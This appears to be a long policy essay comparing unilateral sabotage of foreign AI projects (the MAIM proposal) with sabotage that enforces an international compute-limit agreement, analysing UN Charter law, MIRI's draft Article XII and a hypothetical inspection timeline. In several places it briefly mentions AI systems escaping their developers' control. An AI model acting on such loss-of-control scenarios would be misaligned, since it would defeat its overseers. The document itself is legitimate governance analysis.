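# Sabotage as Enforcement of an International AI Agreement, Compared with Unilateral Action

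## The two arrangements and the rules on force

Sabotage of an AI project means one state deliberately disabling another's project through a cyber operation, seizure of equipment or physical attack. States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes for decades, and some strategists expect them to do the same to AI projects. Two arrangements are under discussion. In the first, unilateral action, a state decides on its own that a rival's project is too dangerous and acts against it. In the second, states first make an international agreement that prohibits or caps specified AI development, such as training above a set amount of computation, and then use sabotage against whoever breaks it. People who favour such an agreed limit tend to assume that it makes sabotage more defensible and less likely to lead to war, but that depends a good deal on who orders the sabotage.

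Suppose State A's intelligence service has satellite images of a new hall in State B with a power supply large enough for a small city. Several thousand AI chips that B's companies bought last year are not at the address on the customs papers. An engineer who has left B says the hall houses a training run far above the permitted ceiling and that the run will finish in about ten weeks. B says the hall serves banks and a weather service. A's analysts think the engineer is probably right, and A has the means to disable the hall.

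An agreed limit can handle this in three quite different ways, which with unilateral action makes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who judges B's project | Who decides on sabotage | Who outside A can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral action | A's government, by its own standard | A's government | Nobody |
| Self-judged enforcement | A's government, by the standard in the agreement | A's government | Nobody beforehand; other parties can object afterwards |
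| Council-approved enforcement | The agreement's governing council | The same council | Any council member whose vote the agreement requires |
| Security Council mandate | The UN Security Council | The UN Security Council | Any one of its five permanent members, or any seven members who withhold their votes |

Politicians would call every row except the top one "multilateral", but that label leaves out most of what matters. Under self-judged enforcement, the same ministers in A review the same evidence at the same time as they would under unilateral action. B's position differs if it signed the agreement, because it has then broken a promise, and A can point to a text that both governments accepted. Under unilateral action, B has no agreed limit to break, and "prohibited" means only that A objects. If B never signed, the two arrangements are nearly the same.

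Council approval adds a more substantial check, because at least one other government has to see the evidence and agree. Its value depends on who sits on the council. Two close allies of A may approve the request with little scrutiny, while a patron of B may refuse it whatever the engineer says. More outside control also takes up more of the ten weeks available and lets more governments block a justified operation for bad reasons. The benefit is a better chance of catching a false alarm, a judgement that a prohibited project exists when it does not. Another government might find, before A acts, that the hall really does serve banks.

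### Why AI projects can be found and disabled

Supporters of a limit worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the White House, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), so official statements about super intelligence are often about AI in general.

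In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) name four dangers of advanced AI: humans lose control of the system, somebody misuses it, great powers go to war over it, or it entrenches an authoritarian order. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt, and they regard loss of control as the default outcome if ASI is built soon. A government that does not share that view may still consider sabotage because it fears that B will succeed and gain a decisive military advantage.

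States can act on either fear because frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, depends on large physical facilities. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity, and buildings to house and cool the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its verification scheme on this fact. The chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, which leaves records. Electricity use, open-source intelligence and whistleblowers give further clues. Relying on such facilities also makes a project fragile. A run stops if it loses its chips, power or building, and a state that cannot make advanced chips will struggle to replace them.

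Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips compute, and a data centre running existing models may look much like one training a new model. Size is also a weaker clue than it seems. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), well below the scale of today's largest runs. At the advertised speed of Nvidia's B200 chip and half utilization, that is roughly 5,000 chip-days, or a hundred chips running for seven weeks. A hundred chips do not need a building with the power supply of a small city. Because algorithms improve, a run of any given size yields a more capable model each year, so the projects of concern could become smaller.

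Barnett and Scher make the same point about deterrence by sabotage. They argue that it stays stable only while states can see into each other's projects and reach them, and that both conditions hold now but may not last. They also note that security at the big AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments look in and interfere. A government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to upset that balance by spreading its chips out and guarding them better. Even a successful operation mostly just delays B's project, since B's engineers keep their knowledge.

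### What the UN Charter permits

The United Nations Charter's basic rule on force is Article 2(4), which prohibits member states from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, and from force that is otherwise inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Bombing the hall in B is plainly a use of force. A cyber operation that ruins the equipment is a harder case, because the Charter dates from 1945 and does not define force. Since Article 2(4) also covers threats, a policy of deterring rivals by promising to bomb their data centres conflicts with it even before any bombing takes place.

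The prohibition has two exceptions. One is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". That right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. Training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, so A's lawyers would struggle to justify force as self-defence during the ten weeks.

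The other way is through Chapter VII. The Security Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 39 does not limit threats to the peace to weapons, so the Council could in principle decide that a training run is one. It may call for provisional measures under Article 40, such as a demand that State B stop the run and admit inspectors. Article 41 covers pressure short of armed force, such as cutting trade and communications. If the Council considers that such measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, it can take military action under Article 42. The Council has no army of its own. Article 43 provided for states to make forces available under special agreements, but none were ever concluded. In practice the Council authorizes willing states to act, and that authorization is what "Security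 Council mandate" means here.

Security Council authorization to use force can be hard to get. The Council has fifteen members: ten elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms, and five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A decision under Chapter VII needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on the dispute's peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII. If State B is China or the United States, it can therefore veto a resolution allowing other states to use force against it. Scher and colleagues observe that most frontier AI development takes place in those two countries. A permanent member can also use its veto to protect a friendly state. The International Court of Justice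 offers no way around the veto, because under Article 94 a state that wins a judgment there has to turn to the Security Council if the losing state ignores it.

Under the UN Charter, the parties to an AI agreement probably could not substitute their own council for the Security Council in authorizing force. Article 53 bars regional organizations from enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. An AI agreement with members on every continent would hardly count as regional, but it would be strange if a council set up to regulate computation had more freedom to use force than the regional bodies that the Charter expressly provides for. Enforcement approved by the agreement's council, however careful that council is with the evidence, therefore faces a legal difficulty that enforcement under a Security Council mandate does not.

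### Pre-emptive and preventive force

Without a mandate, A has to argue self-defence, and its case then depends partly on timing. Pre-emptive force responds to an imminent attack, while preventive force responds to a threat that may mature later. The traditional test for pre-emptive force goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later replied that such an act required a need so immediate and overwhelming that it left no other means and no time to deliberate. Some lawyers think that Article 51 ended even this narrow right, because it refers to an attack that "occurs". Many governments still accept the right, but few accept preventive force.

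B's training run looks like a case for prevention. B will have a model in ten weeks, and nobody in A knows what will happen after that. The model might let B coerce A within a year, escape B's control and endanger both countries, or turn out no better than models already on sale. B may not intend to attack, and if the danger is loss of control, there is no attacker in the usual sense.

A can reasonably reply that sabotage works only while the run is under way. Once it ends, B can copy the finished model to any number of places, and disabling the hall achieves little. On this view, a threat is imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass, whenever the harm itself would occur. This makes sense as strategy but is hard to limit as a legal rule, because almost every weapons programme has a last convenient moment for an attack, and any state that wants to bomb a neighbour's laboratory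 could claim that the moment had come. An agreed limit gives A a different argument, that B has crossed a line it had accepted, but a breach of a treaty is still not an armed attack.

### Lawful, legitimate, stabilizing

An action can be legitimate, meaning accepted as rightful, without being legal. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without a Security Council mandate, and an independent international commission afterwards judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. Legal action can also lack legitimacy. Suppose the Council's permanent members authorized sabotage against a small country's AI project while their own companies went on training larger models. The mandate would be legally valid, but much of the world would think the permanent members were colluding to protect their lead.

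"Defensible" covers both ideas and means that there are good legal or moral reasons for the act. "Stabilizing" means that the arrangement makes war less likely, and one can be true without the other. Even if A is right about the hall, holds a valid mandate and has the support of most governments, B might still fire missiles at A the next morning. Conversely, a threat that no court would uphold might keep every state from starting a dangerous run.

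Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold AI back by threatening sabotage, and as low in a world with a coordinated halt. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They also compare a world with an agreement to a world without one, which is not quite the same as comparing sabotage under an agreement with sabotage outside one. An agreement might prevent war mainly because states comply and nobody needs to enforce it, in which case we could infer little from the low rating about what happens when enforcement is needed.

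### No binding limit is in force

At the end of November 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development is in force. The closest thing to one is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, describes as the first legally binding international instrument in the field. The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit training. It has not yet taken effect, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, which the European Union deposited in May 2026.

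Diplomacy has not yet produced an agreement on what AI developers may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold a dialogue. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding covers only how armed forces use the technology, and according to VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. President Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

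Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Under the proposal, developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before building anything more powerful (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A pledge among companies does not bind governments or give them a right to sabotage a company that breaks it.

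Nobody has ever enforced an international limit on AI, so evidence about how enforcement would go has to come from draft agreements and analogies, especially the attempts to disarm Iraq and to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect rival states to deter one another by being ready to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, without needing an agreed limit. Supporters of an agreed limit, such as Scher and colleagues, would keep sabotage as a last resort against those who violate it. Critics of both positions think the risk of error and retaliation makes sabotage a poor basis for AI policy, whoever authorizes it.

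## The case for states acting on their own

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the fullest argument for unilateral action in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper that proposed MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Hendrycks and Khoja answered the paper's critics six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

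The paper forecasts that great powers will hold each other back from ASI by threatening sabotage, whether or not anyone thinks this is a good idea. It also recommends that governments accept this standoff and make it more stable, because it is the safest path they are likely to get. A reader can believe the forecast and still dread it, but responses to the paper have sometimes confused the forecast with the recommendation, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

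### Why a state would act

Suppose the hall in State B is training a system that B hopes will do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible route to dominance. Critics had objected that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, too close for either to pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough, because a country whose AI systems design their own successors might turn a small lead into an enormous one.

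If State B keeps control of its AI system, it has the equivalent of a vast staff of superhuman scientists and can develop new weapons faster than State A can counter them, perhaps including weapons that defeat A's nuclear deterrent. If B loses control, A is still in danger, and so are B's own allies. Because A's survival is at stake in both cases, its officials can agree on the threat without settling which outcome is likelier.

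B may promise to use its system peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, for example. Delaney explains that once a country has overwhelming power, outside pressure can no longer make it keep its word. He considers having B train the model to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but suspects that a government would be reluctant to restrict itself so tightly.

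If A cannot rely on promises, it has reason to act while B's project is still fragile. The early steps need no change of doctrine, since intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that protecting the project would be slow and expensive for B, and a country in a race does not want to lose time.

Delaney breaks the forecast into three conditions, any of which could fail, with the United States as the leader and China as the country that resorts to sabotage. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect ASI in American hands to end its standing as a great power or bring down its government. Given that, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. Given both, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance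 that all three conditions hold is therefore about 25%.

These are one researcher's guesses, and the way he set them up probably makes the total too low. If the threat of sabotage deterred the United States from racing, China would have no reason to attack, and Delaney's second condition would fail even though deterrence had worked. Still, it matters a lot whether the true figure is nearer 25% or 90%. If states are going to sabotage each other anyway, discussing it beforehand and agreeing on some restraints can only help. If they probably are not, a government that adopts MAIM may create a standoff that would not otherwise exist. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saw little sign of such thinking in Washington or Beijing. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest over who puts AI to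 best use.

### Why the threat might deter

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics have taken the comparison too literally, because MAD deters by threatening retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables the dangerous project before anyone has used it. They therefore reject the objection, made by Delaney and by Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that states could not count on retaliation or be sure who had attacked them. A state has little reason to start a training run it expects to lose, even if it never learns who ruined it.

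*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, raises a harder objection. State B loses its programme if it halts, and also if it races and state A sabotages it, so B might as well race and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose, for illustration, that B would gain 100 from ASI and lose 1 from a ruined training run. Racing then benefits B on average if its chance of finishing before A stops it is above about 1%, and no intelligence service can promise to catch 99 projects in 100. A can change this by making failure worse for B. If failure also meant a war in which B lost 100, B would need a better than even chance of finishing first. On these numbers, quiet sabotage delays a determined rival without deterring it, and most of the deterrence comes from threats that could start a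 war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They say MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race whatever the consequences, because that state must spend money on protection instead of research. Their better answer is that A can aim its threats at particular methods. If A threatens only fully automated AI research, B can keep human researchers in charge and continue the rest of its programme. B then gives up much less by complying than it would if it had to give up everything, so a modest threat may be enough. But B must believe that A will leave the permitted work alone.

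### The escalation ladder

Under the MAIM proposal, states would escalate in stages, from spying on a rival's project through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical attacks on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the proposal keeps physical attacks as a last resort. Delaney's own list extends to nuclear weapons, though he thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

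The stages let A show how worried it is before it does anything drastic. B learns which activities A will not tolerate, and the two governments have time to talk. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even if all other communication has failed, a rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line.

This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. A ruined training run can deter B from trying again even if B doesn't know who ruined it. But B won't learn what A objects to if B's engineers attribute the failure to bad cooling, or if B blames a third country. Covert sabotage is the least provocative kind because B may not notice it or may be able to ignore it, but that also makes it a poor way to send a message. To make the message clear, A has to claim responsibility, and B's leaders then have to respond publicly.

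Cyberattack and covert sabotage, on the lower part of the ladder, may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at the largest projects to improve, partly because AI systems will help to find and fix weaknesses. If these methods fail, A's remaining option is to fire missiles at a data centre, and it may hit the wrong one.

Despite these problems, A can start tomorrow. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the simpler forms of MAIM need no new treaty. That is an advantage while no binding limit exists. A treaty on AI training would take years to negotiate, and B could refuse to sign it, while B's training run would finish in ten weeks. A policy that depends on B's consent cannot help A in that time, so supporters of an agreed limit have to say what A should do until they get one.

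Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a treaty would fail without a threat behind it, because rivals who distrust each other will not halt voluntarily unless somebody can detect and stop violations. This concern has some merit. Many treaties let a party stop complying if another cheats, but that is little use if the cheater gains a decisive lead first. However, the argument shows only that an agreement needs some means of enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, while admitting that concrete proposals are scarce. Even if enforcement requires sabotage, the parties could provide for it in the treaty, so the argument does not show that unilateral threats have to come first.

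### "Unilateral and coercive"

Rehman and his co-authors called the threat to sabotage ASI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are only trying to preserve some balance of power. They add that other states can regard a bid for dominance through ASI as an act of war.

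The charge is literally correct, and the reply does not dispute it. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when to act and gets its way by threatening damage. But that does not settle whether the threat is wrong, because a country resisting an invasion also acts without anyone's permission and uses force to make the invader leave. Hendrycks and Khoja need to show that an ASI project resembles an invasion closely enough to justify the same freedom to act.

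The strongest case for unilateral sabotage involves a government that announces that it wants to dominate its rivals, automates its AI research to do so, and refuses every offer to talk. If that government were a year from being able to disarm every other state, it would be odd to insist that they wait until it attacked. Sabotage by a single state could then be morally defensible, though it would still be hard to justify under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

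Real cases will rarely be so clear. A company in B may automate its research only to sell better software, and A's analysts may see the same chips and electricity use as they would in a military programme. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the danger to A is the same whatever the company intends. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the project, but it is no longer about aggression. It treats B's project more like a failing reactor near the border, which A objects to because an accident would kill its people. If A fears an accident, it has to apply the same standard to its own laboratories, which may be running equally risky experiments.

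The balance-of-power defence similarly requires that A, like B, give up trying to dominate. MAIM is mutual in that B can threaten A's projects too, but it does not require a state to stop its own work before it sabotages a rival's. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to a general audience, is less even-handed than the reply to critics. It describes MAIM as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict the ambitions of rivals. If the United States sabotages a Chinese project and then carries on towards ASI, it is protecting its lead, and the RAND description fits what it is doing.

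The original paper's definition of MAIM, which Mazarr quotes, uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja prefer "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. "Pre-emption" is the more respectable term, but most ASI projects that a state might want to sabotage would be cases for prevention, like the hall in B. The comparison with Iran is also one-sided, because Iran had no similar means of disabling American nuclear facilities.

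So the reply succeeds for the extreme case but does not settle the ordinary one. The ordinary case lacks a definition of a dangerous project that B accepted beforehand and that also applies to A. An agreed limit would provide that definition.

### Could threats lead to an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja do not object to such a limit. They recommend talks to clarify which activities would provoke sabotage, and transparency and verification measures such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists jointly controlled off-switches among the things that could stabilize a standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja describe these tools as "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements", and they expect MAIM to hold for some years until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

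Supporters of unilateral action and supporters of an agreed limit therefore disagree partly about what should come first. Scher and colleagues would have states sign an agreement first and keep sabotage in reserve. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will not build a verification system until they have a strong reason to, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. Mazarr would instead begin with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

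Reciprocity is the most promising route from threats to shared rules. Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But a China frightened enough of ASI to take that risk would probably also accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown. Each government would then trade something it wanted for something it wanted more. Each would also have reason to support verification, because a government that can prove its data centre is harmless is less likely to have it sabotaged over a false alarm.

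Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence might also help by slowing development, while cooperation makes better use of the years gained. They also expect deterrence to weaken as projects become smaller. A sensible government might respond by trading its threat for a treaty while the threat still works, though the same trend could lead a nervous one to strike before it loses the chance.

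The Cold War gives this route some support, because fear did help to produce verification. The United States and the Soviet Union lived under mutual threat for years before they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, in which each promised not to interfere with the satellites that the other used to check compliance. But each side could let the other count its missile silos without becoming defenceless, because it also had submarines that the other could not find. Under MAIM, each side is meant to leave its AI projects exposed. If B tells inspectors where its chips are, it may also be giving A a list of targets, and it has no equivalent of the submarines.

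B therefore has a strong incentive to hide. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure so that nobody can cripple it with a first strike. A companion proposal by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, take it as ample confirmation of belligerent intent if a rival hardens its projects, brushes off demands for transparency and ignores earlier warnings. They may be right, but a frightened government might do the same after someone has sabotaged its data centre twice. The more A relies on threats, the harder it becomes to tell belligerence from fear, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that enough hostility could destroy most of the cooperation that deterrence was meant to encourage.

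Some states would also lose by giving up the threat of sabotage. China can offer to slow its own AI development, which the United States would value, but Russia has much less to slow down. Delaney thinks Russia therefore has more reason than China to sabotage others, since it cannot otherwise compete. Its ability to disrupt other countries' projects might be its main source of leverage in a negotiation, so it would be reluctant to give that up. The leading country has a different reason to keep its threats. Under unilateral action, it can try to stop its rivals and still hope to escape sabotage itself, whereas a treaty would cap its own training runs from the first day.

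Even after a successful transition, individual states might still decide for themselves when to use sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that verification could eventually "supplement" unilateral espionage and sabotage, but they do not say that it would replace them or ask states to give up the right to act alone once an agreement exists. A government that has spent years preparing to disable a rival's data centres will probably want to keep that option in case the agreement fails. The most likely first result of MAIM's route is therefore that each state judges violations and enforces the agreement itself, perhaps with common inspectors. A's fear of B gives it no obvious reason to go further and let a council refuse its requests to use sabotage.

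## The case for sabotage under an agreed limit

The idea of using force to uphold a limit on AI reached a wide audience on 29 March 2023, when TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought that was far too little. He expected the first superhuman AI to kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would track every AI chip sold, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

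Some people read this as a call for nuclear attacks, and two days later Yudkowsky clarified that he did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons first. He wanted the members to go ahead with a conventional strike even if the other country threatened to use nuclear weapons. He also gave a reason for announcing this in advance that holds even if he is wrong about AI. Suppose the United States, Britain and China sincerely believe that a Russian training run could kill everybody, and would bomb it whatever Russia threatened. If Russia thinks they are bluffing, it will build the data centre, and both sides will end up in a war that neither expected. Russia therefore needs to know what the others believe.

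That is a good argument for stating red lines clearly, but a single state could do that just as well without any agreement. Yudkowsky defended the agreement itself by distinguishing lawful force, which backs every law and treaty, from unlawful force, while accepting that lawful force is sometimes wrong. But his example was a country that had not signed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that attacking countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty" is not treaty enforcement. Another replied that a state that flagrantly ignored the Biological Weapons Convention could also expect retaliation, plausibly including military force, even if it had never joined. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and called his proposal "extraordinary", though he cited Israel's 1981 raid on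 an Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

For a country that never signed, the 2023 proposal looks a lot like unilateral action by several states at once. One important difference is that the states doing the bombing would already have given up large training runs themselves, which MAIM does not require of any state.

### What the draft agreement would limit

MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the general idea into a draft agreement of fifteen articles in November 2025. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, would cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and the cap, developers would have to hand over their code, give supervised access to their data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's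 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The parties would also ban some research, including work on much more efficient training methods.

The ceiling is low enough that it would have made two existing models illegal: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because algorithms would improve before the agreement took effect.

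An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips and check what they are computing.

Arms-control treaties usually leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for writing it down. Deterrence works better when a government tempted to cheat knows what will follow, especially if that government sees ASI as a prize and does not believe the warnings. An explicit text can also set rules for when states may act and when they must stop. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, adds that a state that understood the danger might attack a rival's project with or without a treaty, and that the rest of the draft gives that state other options, such as inspections and a dispute-resolution procedure.

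As with MAIM, much depends on whether states would sabotage each other's projects anyway. If they would otherwise hesitate, an article listing sabotage as a permitted response might make it more common. In that case, the agreement would be an improvement only if its rules were fairly tight.

### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII calls these responses Protective Actions. They include cyber operations, seizure of chips, military attacks on AI hardware and the physical disabling of facilities. The article does not rank them, so A would not have to try a cyber operation before a missile strike unless the general requirement of necessity made it obligatory.

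The central permission is in the second paragraph of Article XII. Where there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is pursuing ASI in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions". Because the wording is singular, A can act without a vote, a finding by the Executive Council, or a second government that has seen the evidence. Article XI lets the Council recommend Protective Actions once it has found a violation, but A is free to ignore this collective route. Most of what Article XII authorizes is therefore enforcement by a state acting on its own judgment. The article bases this permission on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, a basis many lawyers would dispute.

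Scher and colleagues do not define "credible", and A would not have to show its evidence to anyone beforehand. They are more precise about what the evidence has to establish. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build ASI, so A would need to find out only how large B's training run is, not what B's engineers intend. The presumption would apply even to a company that only wanted better software. This is an improvement on unilateral action, under which A's analysts have to guess at motives. However, the presumption covers only the training limits. If B has hidden several thousand chips and A does not know what they are computing, B has broken the rule on declaring chips, but A still lacks evidence that B is pursuing ASI.

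If inaction would be a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can also change the training limits for thirty days, effective immediately and without prior Council approval. A training run that B started legally could therefore become a violation partway through.

Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. Outside "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", other measures must come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI describes this as a duty to avoid force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives, but the article doesn't require anyone to show that the earlier measures failed. A country could cancel some visas on Monday and bomb a data center on Friday. MIRI's summary also leaves out the exception for time-sensitive situations, which covers almost every suspicious training run because sabotage is of little use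 once a run has ended.

Any action must also be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality normally limits force by comparing the harm it does with the harm it prevents. But the draft defines ASI as AI capable of destroying humanity, so the comparison rules out very little. Suppose A's analysts think there is a one-in-a-million chance that the hall will lead to the deaths of eight billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, so an attack that kills a few hundred civilians looks proportionate. Anyone worried enough to consider sabotage will put the chance much higher. A separate paragraph tells parties to minimize harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Necessity is the more useful restraint, because A may not bomb the building if a cyber operation would stop the run.

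The fifth paragraph bans using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. It does not mention holding back an economic competitor, which is probably the motive B would suspect first. The training ceiling partly addresses this, since A cannot use B's delay to build a larger model of its own. But chips also run existing models, so A would gain commercially if B lost several thousand of them. Article XII also does not require A to comply with the agreement itself before it acts. A government that was secretly exceeding the ceiling could sabotage a rival for doing the same.

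A must publish a statement when it acts, "or as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the purpose, identify the activities and equipment A is targeting, and set out the conditions on which A will stop. This would fix one of the main weaknesses of covert sabotage, that the victim may not know who did it or why. But the statement does not have to include the evidence, so other governments might be unable to check A's reasons. An intelligence service that wanted to reuse its access to B's computers might also claim for years that security did not permit publication.

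A's action has to end when the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, when B's chips have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or when A decides that the threat has passed. B can therefore get the operation called off by admitting inspectors instead of fighting back. This would matter a great deal in a blockade or a long cyber campaign, but much less in an air raid, which is over before anyone can certify compliance.

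The most surprising clause is the eighth, in which the parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. By signing, B agrees in advance to tolerate an attack on its own data centre. Yet the promise covers only actions that meet the article's other requirements, and B will nearly always be able to argue that A's did not, because the evidence was thin or A could have tried sanctions for longer. B's government would also be under great pressure at home to respond. The clause might do more to restrain third countries. An ally of B that had signed the agreement could cite the promise as a reason to stay out, and A's public statement would give the ally some assurance that A did not want territory.

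Finally, the Executive Council reviews every Protective Action after the event. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the state responsible, make that state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. A small country would have to take these penalties seriously, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. The listed remedies do not include compensation, so if A destroyed a harmless data centre, B would have to pay for a new one even if A were punished.

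### Ten weeks under the draft's deadlines

To see how the articles fit together, suppose A and B have both signed, and neither is the United States or China. The hall contains 5,000 undeclared chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's B200. The ten-week run has just begun and, at half utilization, will pass the ceiling after about a day and finish at roughly 70 times the ceiling.

A knows about the hall partly from the engineer who left B. Article X would protect him, since the parties must offer asylum to people who report violations in good faith and may not retaliate against their families. More engineers might then come forward, although some of their reports would be wrong.

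On day 0, A notifies B, the Executive Council and the head of the Technical Body of its concern. B has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to clarify. On day 5, B repeats that the hall serves banks and a weather service. A is not satisfied and asks for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Both Council members must consent. The draft sets no deadline for their answer, but this example assumes that Washington and Beijing take two days. B then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and during that time officials from another party can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. A and B must both approve the team, which can be drawn from lists of inspectors that the Technical Body already keeps.

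The inspectors enter on day 8. By then the run has used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-R1, so B is far past the legal limit. But the run still needs nearly nine weeks to finish. If the hall serves banks, A finds out without having attacked anybody. If it doesn't, A has time to impose sanctions, go to the Security Council and ask the Executive Council for a recommendation. Other governments will also have seen evidence that did not come from A's spies. If B refuses to let the inspectors in, that is some evidence of a violation, but not proof, because the hall might contain military secrets unrelated to AI.

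The procedure could go faster, because Article X lets A request an inspection immediately, without waiting for B's explanation. If the Council agreed the same day, the inspectors would arrive on day 1. This is very quick for arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has up to ten days just to answer a request for clarification.

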